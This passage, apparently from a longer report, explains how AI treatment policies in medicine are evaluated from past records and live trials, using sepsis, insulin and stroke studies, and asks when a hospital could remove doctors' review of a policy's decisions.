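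A health service that wants the gains without a permanent second tier of care could approve a weaker policy only where there is no doctor, and set a date for reconsidering the approval. It could also protect its budget for doctors and specialists, so that savings from the policy pay for treating the people it refers. The officials responsible for meeting these conditions are the same ones who allowed the shortage to develop, so the approval should lapse automatically if they don't meet them. Because this would take the policy away from patients who may have nothing else, the approval could be extended for existing patients only, which would still stop the service from moving anyone new onto the cheaper care.

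## What past records can show about an untried policy

A health service that lets a weaker policy treat people who have no doctor still needs to know how well the policy performs, and a hospital that wants to replace its doctors needs to know this even more precisely. Nobody can count a policy's successes before it has treated anyone, so developers use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the policy's value from records of other people's decisions. As with bail, the records contain outcomes only for the decisions those people made.

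### Reweighting past patients

Suppose a ward's doctors gave either drug A or drug B to 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Only 100 patients got B, and most of those were mildly ill.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered on A | 399 of 420 (95%) | 240 of 480 (50%) | 639 of 900 (71%) |
| Recovered on B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

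In total, 719 of the 1,000 patients recovered (71.9%). A developer now proposes a policy that gives everyone B. B did worse than A among both mild and severe patients. Its overall figure in the right-hand column is higher than A's only because doctors mostly gave B to people who were likely to recover anyway. Severity is a *confounder* because it affected both the choice of drug and the outcome.

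*Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each record a weight. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the doctors would take it for a patient in the same state:

w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

Here π is the new policy, μ is the doctors' practice, a is the action and s is the patient's state. Records of patients who took A get a weight of 0, because the new policy would never give them A. The doctors gave B to 16% of mild patients and 4% of severe patients, so those records get weights of 1/0.16 = 6.25 and 1/0.04 = 25. The weighted number of recoveries is 72 × 6.25 + 8 × 25 = 650, so the policy's estimated success rate is 65%, about 7 points below the doctors'. A developer who ignored severity would use the overall rate of 10%, weight every B record by 10 and get 80%.

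Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which details a dataset must keep for this to succeed. Analysts can safely merge two kinds of patient only if both have the same relevant weights. On this ward, mild patients have a weight of 6.25 and severe patients a weight of 25, so if the hospital deleted the severity column, nobody could recover the policy's value, however many patients it added. If the doctors had given B to 10% of each group, both weights would be 10 and the column would be unnecessary, which is the situation a randomised trial deliberately creates.

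The factor missing from the data is often something nobody wrote down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning models assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and gives a clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example. A doctor who thinks a patient is sicker than their recorded measurements indicate may treat that patient differently. Statistics alone can't reveal whether this happened, so someone who knows the ward has to judge whether the records contain everything that guided its doctors.

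### Five decisions in a row

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula for N patients:

wᵢ = the product, over patient i's decisions, of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

where Rᵢ is patient i's total reward. Suppose doctors choose drug B in 10% of cases at each of five decisions, whatever they chose before, and the new policy always chooses B. The chance that a patient received B all five times is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A hospital with 1,000 records has a 99% chance of holding no match at all, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If one patient does match and survives, the estimate is 100,000 × 1 / 1,000 = 100, which as a survival rate means 10,000%. These absurd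 answers average out to the right one over a huge number of hospitals, but that doesn't help the hospital that has to decide. It would need 10 million records to expect 100 matches.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias. With only one match, the estimate is that patient's outcome, so estimated survival is either 0% or 100%.

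Analysts can detect the problem by calculating the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of records if they all have the same weight, and 1 if only one record matches the new policy. On the ward with mild and severe patients, the 100 people who took B count as only 64, because the 20 severe ones carry half the total weight. Policies closer to current practice have much larger effective sample sizes. If the new policy chose B 20% of the time at each of the five decisions, instead of always, the 1,000 records would count as about 590.

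Gottesman and colleagues tried to evaluate a learned policy for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, the policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had received everything the policy recommended. Those patients also had unusually short records, averaging fewer than four decisions, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, the effective sample size was only 167.

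Dividing a stay into shorter steps creates more chances for the policy to disagree with the clinicians. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours for the same patients. In a test set of about 2,750 stays, the effective sample size for one type of policy was about 306 with eight-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps. Estimated survival was close to 100% for candidate policies with very small effective samples and fell as the samples grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with very little evidence behind it.

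### Predicting outcomes instead of matching histories

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for complete matches. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected if a patient in state s receives action a and the new policy makes every later decision. The analyst works backwards. For the last of five decisions, a model learns to predict the final outcome from the patient's state and the drug given. At the fourth decision, the recorded outcome is no longer the right target, because the doctors may have chosen A afterwards. The analyst replaces it with the model's prediction of what would have followed if the new policy had chosen next:

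target for Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the patient's next state. After repeating this back to the first decision, the analyst averages the predictions for the policy's opening choices.

In the five-decision example, about 100 of the 1,000 patients received B at each step, so the records contain some data on B at every step even though nobody received it five times. Using these data to estimate the effect of five doses requires assuming that the effect can be pieced together from single doses given to different people. Suppose B builds up in the body and damages the kidneys after the fourth dose. No patient in the records suffered this damage, so the estimate will miss it unless the recorded state tracks the build-up and the model can extrapolate from it.

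Some developers skip this evaluation and report the values that the policy computed during training. Training favors actions with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to select those whose value the model overestimates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) compared both approaches in about 450 training runs on stroke records. The training values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

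A *doubly robust* estimate combines a prediction with importance weights. For a single decision, the analyst averages this quantity over all patients:

m(s, π(s)) + w × (y − m(s, a))

Here m is the outcome that a model predicts and y is what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of all patients would recover on B, which is right for mild patients but far too high for severe ones. It expected 18 of the 20 severe patients who took B to recover, and 8 did. Each of the ten missing recoveries has a weight of 25, so together they subtract 250 recoveries per 1,000 patients and lower the estimate from 90% to the correct 65%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, there would have been no errors to multiply, and the answer would also have been 65%. The estimate can therefore be correct even if either the model or the weights are wrong. If both leave out severity, the estimate is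 80% again.

A bad model can still influence the result when there are few records to correct it. In the sepsis study, a doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors, but the advantage vanished when Gottesman and colleagues used weights alone. They calculated that the model's extremely optimistic prediction for the policy corresponded to no deaths and to stays less than half the usual length.

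### Releasing a policy only above a lower bound

An estimate of 65% or 80% is not enough for a decision, since chance could explain part of the difference from current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published in 2015, propose a release rule that allows for this. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the probability that the method returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. If the minimum is the value of current practice, the rule is to release a policy only when

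lower bound on V(new policy) > V(current practice)

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a simple way to calculate the bound:

lower bound = average − t × σ / √n

The average is over the weighted outcomes, σ is their standard deviation, n is the number of records, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample.

The lower bound allows for chance but not for confounding. If nobody had recorded severity on the ward, every B record would have a weight of 10 and the policy would appear to succeed 80% of the time, although its true success rate is 65%. With 1,000 records, the lower bound would be about 66%, which is below the doctors' 71.9%, so the ward would correctly keep its doctors. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the bound would rise to about 75.5% and the ward would wrongly release the policy.

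*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy developed from records of 3,051 intensive care admissions for sepsis in Amsterdam, with 2,136 used for training and the rest for evaluation and testing. The 95% lower bound on the policy's expected reward exceeded the doctors' average. The policy withheld steroids on 62% of patient-days in the test set, compared with 52% for the doctors. But doctors have historically reserved steroids for sicker patients, who die more often, and the researchers expected this to bias the policy towards giving none. Doctors may still overuse steroids, but the policy's lower bound is weak evidence that they do.

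The weights also require the probability that the existing decision-maker would take each action. That probability is known exactly if the existing decision-maker is a computer program that chooses partly at random, as some recommendation systems do. For doctors, an analyst has to estimate it, and errors multiply from one decision to the next. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out that two leading methods assume the old policy is known. It also writes the guarantee with some slack:

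P( V(new) ≥ V(current) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

ζ plays the same part as the non-inferiority margin m, so someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

One of those methods deals sensibly with thin data. If a combination of state and action appears fewer than a chosen number of times in the records, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy. An insulin policy built this way would depart from the doctors' decisions for common kinds of patient and imitate them for rare ones. This avoids guessing about the rare patients but gives up possible improvements in their treatment.

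Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new driving policy replaces the current one when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The new policy then becomes the standard for the next candidate. The method treats that standard as exact, although it is also an estimate from test data. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper limit on the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the risk allowed in each round. With δ at 5%, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it gives no assurance. The true risk may be lower.

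### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to outperform doctors using past records is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. Its developers trained it on records from one American hospital and tested it on those from 128 others. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher values mean better survival, weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician a median of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have chosen.

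A bad policy can easily produce this second finding. Five months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a similar sepsis policy. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. The curves were also U-shaped for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable. Doctors give very large doses mainly to patients close to death, and most of the doses these policies recommended were small by comparison, so the patients with large gaps were mostly the sickest.

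Importance sampling had a similar flaw. In one test by Gottesman and colleagues, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, ahead of the doctors' own. This was because the only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had received neither drug, and they were the least ill.

Jeter and colleagues (2019) found the same thing when they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician, and they called for a more aggressive debate. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-treatment estimate counts only the healthiest patients, but argued that this bias could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients,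 all of whom had received both drugs.

The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But if an evaluation method can rate withholding treatment above the doctors' decisions, its ratings of other policies are also doubtful. The developers pointed out that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That rules out the strangest recommendations at any one step. But a patient's record had about 14 steps on average, so the records may still contain few patients whose whole treatment matched what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

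Komorowski and colleagues did not claim that the system was ready for patients, and said that it would first need testing on live cases. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) went further in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, claiming "superhuman decision-making" on the basis of past records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* instead presents its policy as a hypothesis to test, and says that a cautious training method cannot remove the bias in how doctors selected patients for treatment.

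### When the records have the wrong timing

Hospital staff record measurements and treatments at irregular times. Most developers sort these records into fixed time windows, or *bins*, before training. Eleven of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used the AI Clinician's four-hour windows. Binning can change which event appears to have caused which.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at midnight. A doctor starts a vasopressor at half past twelve, and the pressure is normal from one o'clock until four. The average from midnight to four is close to normal. If the developer pairs that average with the drug given during those hours, the doctor appears to have given a powerful drug to someone who hardly needed it. A policy trained on such records learns from information the doctor didn't have when making the decision. On a real ward, the policy would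 have to choose a dose at midnight, before the drug had any effect.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) cites research showing that this error, called look-ahead bias, is a significant risk when measurements and treatments come from the same window. Developers won't catch it if they evaluate the policy on test records prepared the same way. An estimate of how far a policy would outperform doctors can therefore be wrong for a reason unrelated to the learning method.

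The standard correction is to pair the measurements from one window with the treatment given in the next. This stops the policy from using later readings, but it can reverse the order of events. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 1 a.m. and raises the patient's insulin ten minutes later. With four-hour windows starting at midnight, the increase appears to be a response to glucose levels before midnight, and the high reading appears to be a result of the increase. Among real intensive care patients on insulin drips, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the pairs of readings and insulin changes that fell in the same window, even with one-hour windows. Averaging the readings within each window also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

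Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on policies in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. The FDA accepts the simulator in place of animal tests for automated insulin systems. The records came from a trained program that stood in for a competent clinician and made decisions at irregular intervals. They trained three learning algorithms on the original records and on versions with steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours, then let each policy treat the virtual patients.

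Policies trained on binned records did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. With four-hour windows, all three did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. Fitted Q-evaluation on the binned records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. A hospital relying on those predictions could have started a human trial of a policy that was worse than its own staff.

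The 60% figure may not carry over to a hospital, because virtual patients are simpler than real ones and the simulation spaced decisions at random, whereas a real doctor returns sooner when a patient is deteriorating. The experiment is still unusually informative because Frost and colleagues could compare each prediction with what the policy achieved, which researchers can rarely do. The same team reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that only three had tested their policies on people in a prospective trial. Two more had used a simulator, and the other 45 had relied entirely on past records. Of the 50 studies, 43 had put their data into regular time steps.

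Sun and Tang estimated that policies trained with one-hour or two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. But their estimates came from binned records, so they may be too optimistic, as in the simulation. Even without correcting for this, most of the confidence intervals for the policies' survival rates included the doctors' rate of 94.1%. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times and using learning methods that allow for irregular gaps. Such methods exist but are rare in healthcare research.

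### Severity in the reward

Rhee found another source of false improvement in records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The learned policy chose drugs to prevent blood clots soon after the stroke and again at discharge. Its reward depended on each patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). When Rhee added a penalty for patients getting worse in the first few days, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's value to be 0.0101 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.0002).

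The policy's apparent gain was only about 6% of what researchers treat as the smallest difference that matters to patients, which is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units. But the p-value was low enough that a developer could have presented it as strong evidence that the policy beats doctors.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. To test this, Rhee used a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and based the new reward only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. If the model predicts a score of 4 and the patient scores 3, the reward is positive, even though a patient with a mild stroke may have scored 1. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

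| Outcome in the reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability at three months, plus early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| The same, after removing baseline severity | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| The same, after removing baseline severity | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

In theory, subtracting a patient's prognosis on arrival from the reward should hardly matter. The prognosis is the same whoever chooses the drugs, so removing it changes the policy's value and the doctors' value by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged. But the gain disappeared, which suggests that the training or the evaluation had confused severity with the effect of treatment. The three-month comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the adjusted reward also dropped an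 extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The final reward for the one-year outcome had neither, and there the gain vanished completely.

A common test for hidden confounding, the *E-value*, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was very high, at 18.37. But the misleading factor was in the records, and the E-value only assesses unrecorded factors.

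The study doesn't show that learned policies are useless for stroke, because doctors at these specialist hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, leaving little to improve. Almost none of the patient information changed between the two decisions, which also removes most of the reason to use reinforcement learning. Rhee's results matter more for other studies that use survival or disability as a reward, since their developers can easily repeat the subtraction and check whether the improvement remains.

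### What records are good for

The first argument for relying on records is that doctors rely on them too. Gottesman and colleagues compare dismissing hospital databases to telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues, and argue that it is unethical to leave data unused if it could improve patients' health. No hospital can run a trial of every policy a developer can train. Records can also cover far more patients than a trial. The trial that gave 75 patients AI-recommended insulin was too small to rule out severe low blood sugar in one patient in 25, while a database of 50,000 patients contains many rare events.

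In some settings, the assumptions behind off-policy evaluation are close to true. One example would be a service in which clinicians renew prescriptions after reading an online form. The policy would use the same form, so the clinicians would have no private impression of the patient to act on. Each renewal is a single decision, and if the policy disagreed with the clinicians in one case out of twenty, most of the records would still be usable. The simulated insulin trial supports this argument. Its clinician was a program that could not respond to how a patient looked, and fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate when the records kept their original timing. If a service like this had good records of patient outcomes, requiring a large trial before every small change could delay improvements for very little gain in safety.

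A policy that mostly repeats what people already do is attractive mainly because it is cheaper. Policies expected to produce much better outcomes depart further from past practice, so fewer records match their decisions.

Records are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. Several of the errors described above make a new policy look better than it is, so one that fails to beat the doctors even on flattering estimates is a poor candidate for a trial. The policy may still be good. If doctors gave drug B to patients who looked close to death, and nobody recorded how they looked, B would seem worse than it is, and a good policy that prescribes B could be rejected. Future patients would then miss an improvement, but approving a bad policy on the same evidence would injure people, so it is reasonable to accept a higher risk of rejecting a good policy.

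A reviewer can also test the evaluation. If it ranks a policy of treating nobody above the ward's doctors, the analyst should discard the estimate. The analyst can repeat the calculation with different time windows and with baseline severity removed from the reward, and report how many candidate policies the developers tried. For importance sampling, Rhee proposes a minimum effective sample size of 10% of the records. Sun and Tang's eight-hour sepsis evaluation would just pass, at 11%, while their one-hour version (under 2%) and Rhee's own stroke records (0.21%) would fail. Rhee derived these checks from a single registry and nobody has validated them elsewhere, so the 10% threshold is a rule of thumb.

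For policies that pass these checks, records can help researchers design a trial. In a separate analysis, Rhee found that individual treatment effects were 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. Rhee treats this as a reason to study those patients separately in a trial, not to change their treatment now.

Even perfect records can't show how often mistakes would still be caught and corrected once a policy decides alone, because doctors were present throughout every stay in these databases. If a dose was too high, somebody may have noticed the patient sweating, given sugar and lowered the next dose, and the record would show a good outcome. An evaluation that attributes that outcome to the original dose would wrongly credit a policy that recommends the same dose with the results of the correction.

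## Live trials and the removal of human review

A hospital eventually has to let a policy act on live cases to find out how patients do without doctors to correct the policy's mistakes. Before then, the hospital can learn a lot at much lower risk.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs. For an insulin policy, they look like this:

| Rung | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
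| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulation | The states, doses and reward describe the real clinical problem | Whether past data can answer it |
| Identification | The records contain comparable patients and the reasons for doctors' choices | Whether the policy is any better than the doctors |
| Estimation | The policy would probably do better on average, if the assumptions hold | Whether that is true in other hospitals and groups |
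| Stress testing | The range of changes under which the policy stays acceptable | How staff and patients react to it |
| Prospective study | What happens to live patients when a ward uses it | Whether the benefit lasts |
| Lifecycle | Whether results hold up as patients, staff and software change | How the next version will do |

A higher rung doesn't make up for a missing lower one. For example, a large trial that rewards early discharge will only show that the policy discharges people early.

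Most policies stop well below the fifth rung. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained 200 versions of an insulin policy and kept the one whose estimated performance on their test patients had the best lower bound. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 reward points on those patients, but only 0.39 on patients from a separate multi-hospital database. Differences between hospitals may explain some of that drop, and some probably comes from choosing a version that did well partly by luck and reporting its score on the same patients. Specialists also judged the policy's doses for 20 past patients and rated them about as highly as senior clinicians' doses, or higher, but no patient has received a dose based on this work.

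Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had reached a prospective trial. Regulators don't always require one. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three devices. Zhao wants every study to state the most advanced stage of testing it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for a clinical result.

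### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on live cases but the staff treating those patients can't see its outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. On past images held back for testing, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, meaning that 90% of the time it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. On live patients, the model flagged every kidney and its area under the curve fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

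The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more right-sided obstructions. Adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the figure rose to 0.85. They could not have discovered this from the old images, which were all JPEGs.

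The researchers had now used the live patients to repair the model, so its score of 0.85 was no longer an independent result. They retrained it and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored 0.91. The model caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 54% of those that did not. They also checked its performance by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area. It caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six, so its true miss rate in girls could still be more than a third.

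A silent trial is less informative for a policy that chooses treatments. It can reveal missing data, absurd doses and how often the policy disagrees with the doctors, but not how patients would have done on the doses they didn't receive. It also doesn't test the policy on the results of its own choices. If the policy would have given 14 units last night and the doctor gave 10, this morning's glucose reading is the result of 10. A policy might look sensible at each decision and still do badly once its errors build on each other. Zhao notes that this risk is greater for policies that differ greatly from past practice.

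Silent trials are therefore a good way to reject a dosing policy or find its faults, but a poor way to approve one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the lead researcher of a project writing guidance for these trials wants them to become mandatory for medical AI. That seems reasonable, since the trials put patients at almost no risk.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy, has gone through a version of this stage, in which its developers showed its recommendations to off-duty intensive care doctors using batches of anonymised patient data. The next step, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* study, is to run it at the bedside in four intensive care units with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. In early 2026, more than seven years after the original paper, the registry still listed the study as not yet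 enrolling.

### How far RL-DITR has climbed

RL-DITR, the insulin system, has been tested further than most. Wang and colleagues first tested it on the same simulated patients they had used to train it. The simulation's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L for held-back patients and 2.3 mmol/L for patients at another hospital. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide, so a policy that controls glucose well in simulated patients may not do so in real ones.

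Besides comparing the system with 15 physicians, the researchers next ran a blinded review in which three experts at a second hospital chose between the system's plans and those of the treating doctors. The experts preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% of the time when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later. The experts were consistent, but their choices did not affect any patient's glucose.

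The researchers then installed the system on a ward, where endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside and decided whether to use them. After using the system for at least two weeks, the doctors repeated the review and adopted 77.5% of the plans, markedly more than the first time. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. The doctors may have learned that the system was good or started checking its plans less carefully. Either way, the care that doctors and software provide together can change even if the software does not.

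The 16-patient trial came last. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, time in range rose from 61% to 86%, and time below range stayed just over 1%. The trial had no control group.

This result can't establish that the system is as good as doctors. To work out how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed, from earlier studies and their own hospital's data, that doctors adjusting insulin would lower mean glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. The system, with doctors checking it, lowered it by 2.5, which is about what the researchers expected from ordinary care. But an estimate from 16 patients could easily be off by 1 mmol/L in either direction, and the patients in the earlier studies may have differed in diet or severity. A control group on the same ward would have dealt with both problems.

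Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals. Ying and colleagues later tested a different system in a trial that did have a control group, but doctors reviewed the doses there too, so neither team's trial tested a policy acting alone.

### Limited release and randomised trials

Before a hospital runs such a trial, it can try the policy on a few patients for whom a mistake would be small and easy to reverse. It might cap the doses, run the policy only when the ward is fully staffed, and add patients once the results meet criteria it set beforehand. Utah, for example, has phased in automated prescription renewals. A limited release can reveal gross faults, but without a control group it has the same weakness as the 16-patient trial.

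The trial should ideally have three groups: doctors alone, doctors with the policy, and the policy alone. If the same doctors treat patients in more than one group, they may pick up habits from the policy and use them on patients in the doctors-alone group. Randomly assigning whole wards to each group avoids most of this, but it requires more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar results.

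Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials for low-risk decisions that come up often. A fitness app might decide at random, several times a day, whether to prompt each user to walk. Each user then provides hundreds of comparisons. The design measures the immediate response, such as steps in the next hour. It works much less well for insulin, because last night's dose affects today's readings.

No ethics committee would let staff watch a patient slip into a coma without intervening, so they must be able to step in during an emergency even in the policy-alone group. The trial therefore tests the policy plus that emergency cover, and a hospital that later removes the cover to save money is using an untested arrangement.

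### A person with a policy is a third decision-maker

The randomised bail experiment in Wisconsin compared three decision-makers: the judge, the judge with a risk score, and the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the score could affect a defendant only through the judge's decision, and they used only first arrests so that one hearing was less likely to influence another. Their published counts show how the three differ:

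| Who decides | Cash bail when the score recommends it | Cash bail when the score recommends release on a signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 43% | 15% |
| Judge who sees the score | 52% | 11% |
| Score alone | 100% | 0% |

When shown the score, the judge followed its recommendations more often but still overruled them in about a quarter of cases. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it), so the score mainly changed who had to pay. Seeing the score did not make the judge significantly more accurate, or any better at picking out the recommendations that deserved to be overruled.

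Nobody could have predicted the middle row from the other two, because a judge might have ignored the score completely or followed it every time. The accuracy of a policy alone therefore can't be inferred from the accuracy of a person using it, or vice versa. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Does human review help?

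The best-known evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average combines gains and losses that depend on whether people or the AI were stronger, a difference that matters a great deal for replacement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, compared with the better of the two, combining people and AI gained 0.46 standard deviations where people were better and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

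*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer version of their 2024 study, had similar results. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

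Picking the better of two noisy results after the fact slightly biases that comparison against the combination. If people and AI were equally good and each group had 50 cases, chance would produce a gap of about 0.08, so it probably doesn't explain all of the 0.35. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and they varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular ward. Peer review also delayed publication, so many of the studies tested weaker models than those available now.

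Human review becomes less useful as the policy improves. If a policy gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 20 of the mistakes but overturns 40 correct decisions leaves 70 errors instead of 50. If the policy makes only 10 mistakes, the same reviewer catches about 4 and still overturns around 40 correct decisions, leaving about 46 errors instead of 10. To be useful, the reviewer would have to become much more selective about overturning decisions as the policy improved.

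*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people fail when reviewing a system's advice: they accept wrong advice because the system seems authoritative, reject right advice they don't understand, and become less vigilant after a long run of accurate outputs. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment that tested whether people are good at catching unusual cases the system has never seen. On three difficult tasks, people with AI did no better than the AI alone.

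### When a hospital may remove review

These results don't justify removing doctors wherever the policy has the better average. They suggest a narrower condition, which compares the policy with the arrangement it would replace:

V(policy alone) ≥ V(person with policy) − m

S(policy alone) ≤ S(person with policy)

V is the policy value as before, m is the non-inferiority margin, and S is the rate of severe errors, such as an insulin dose ten times too high. Current practice includes doctors who already use the policy, so outperforming doctors who work without it isn't enough.

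The second line is there because reviewers can prevent disasters even when they make the average worse. For example, the policy alone might make five tenfold errors in every 10,000 doses. Reviewing doctors might catch four of them but also alter several hundred sound doses, lowering average time in range from 76% to 75%. Removing the doctors would then improve the average but let through the four tenfold errors they would have caught.

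Checking the second line takes a lot of data. To distinguish a rate of five severe errors per 10,000 doses from a rate of one, a trial would need about 30,000 doses in each group, and more in practice because errors in doses given to the same patient are correlated. As with other outcomes, the hospital also has to set a margin that a trial can test.

It may be easier to study the cases where the reviewer changes the dose, since the policy alone and the policy with a reviewer differ mostly in those cases. A panel could examine every change without knowing which dose came from the doctor, and sort the changes into caught errors, harmless changes and new mistakes. If most of the caught errors are tenfold doses, the hospital can block any dose more than double the previous one and then compare the capped policy with the reviewers. If reviewers caught most of them because of how the patient looked,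 a cap won't replace the doctor.

A hospital could also make its reviewers look useless by giving each one 400 doses an hour to approve. The fair comparison is with the review the hospital could reasonably provide, just as the fair human comparator includes tools it could easily introduce.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The choice isn't only between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The policy can decide the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to a doctor. With invented numbers for 1,000 decisions:

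| Arrangement | Errors in 800 clear cases | Errors in 200 uncertain cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors decide everything | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| The policy decides everything | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| The policy decides clear cases, doctors the rest | 8 | 12 | 20 |

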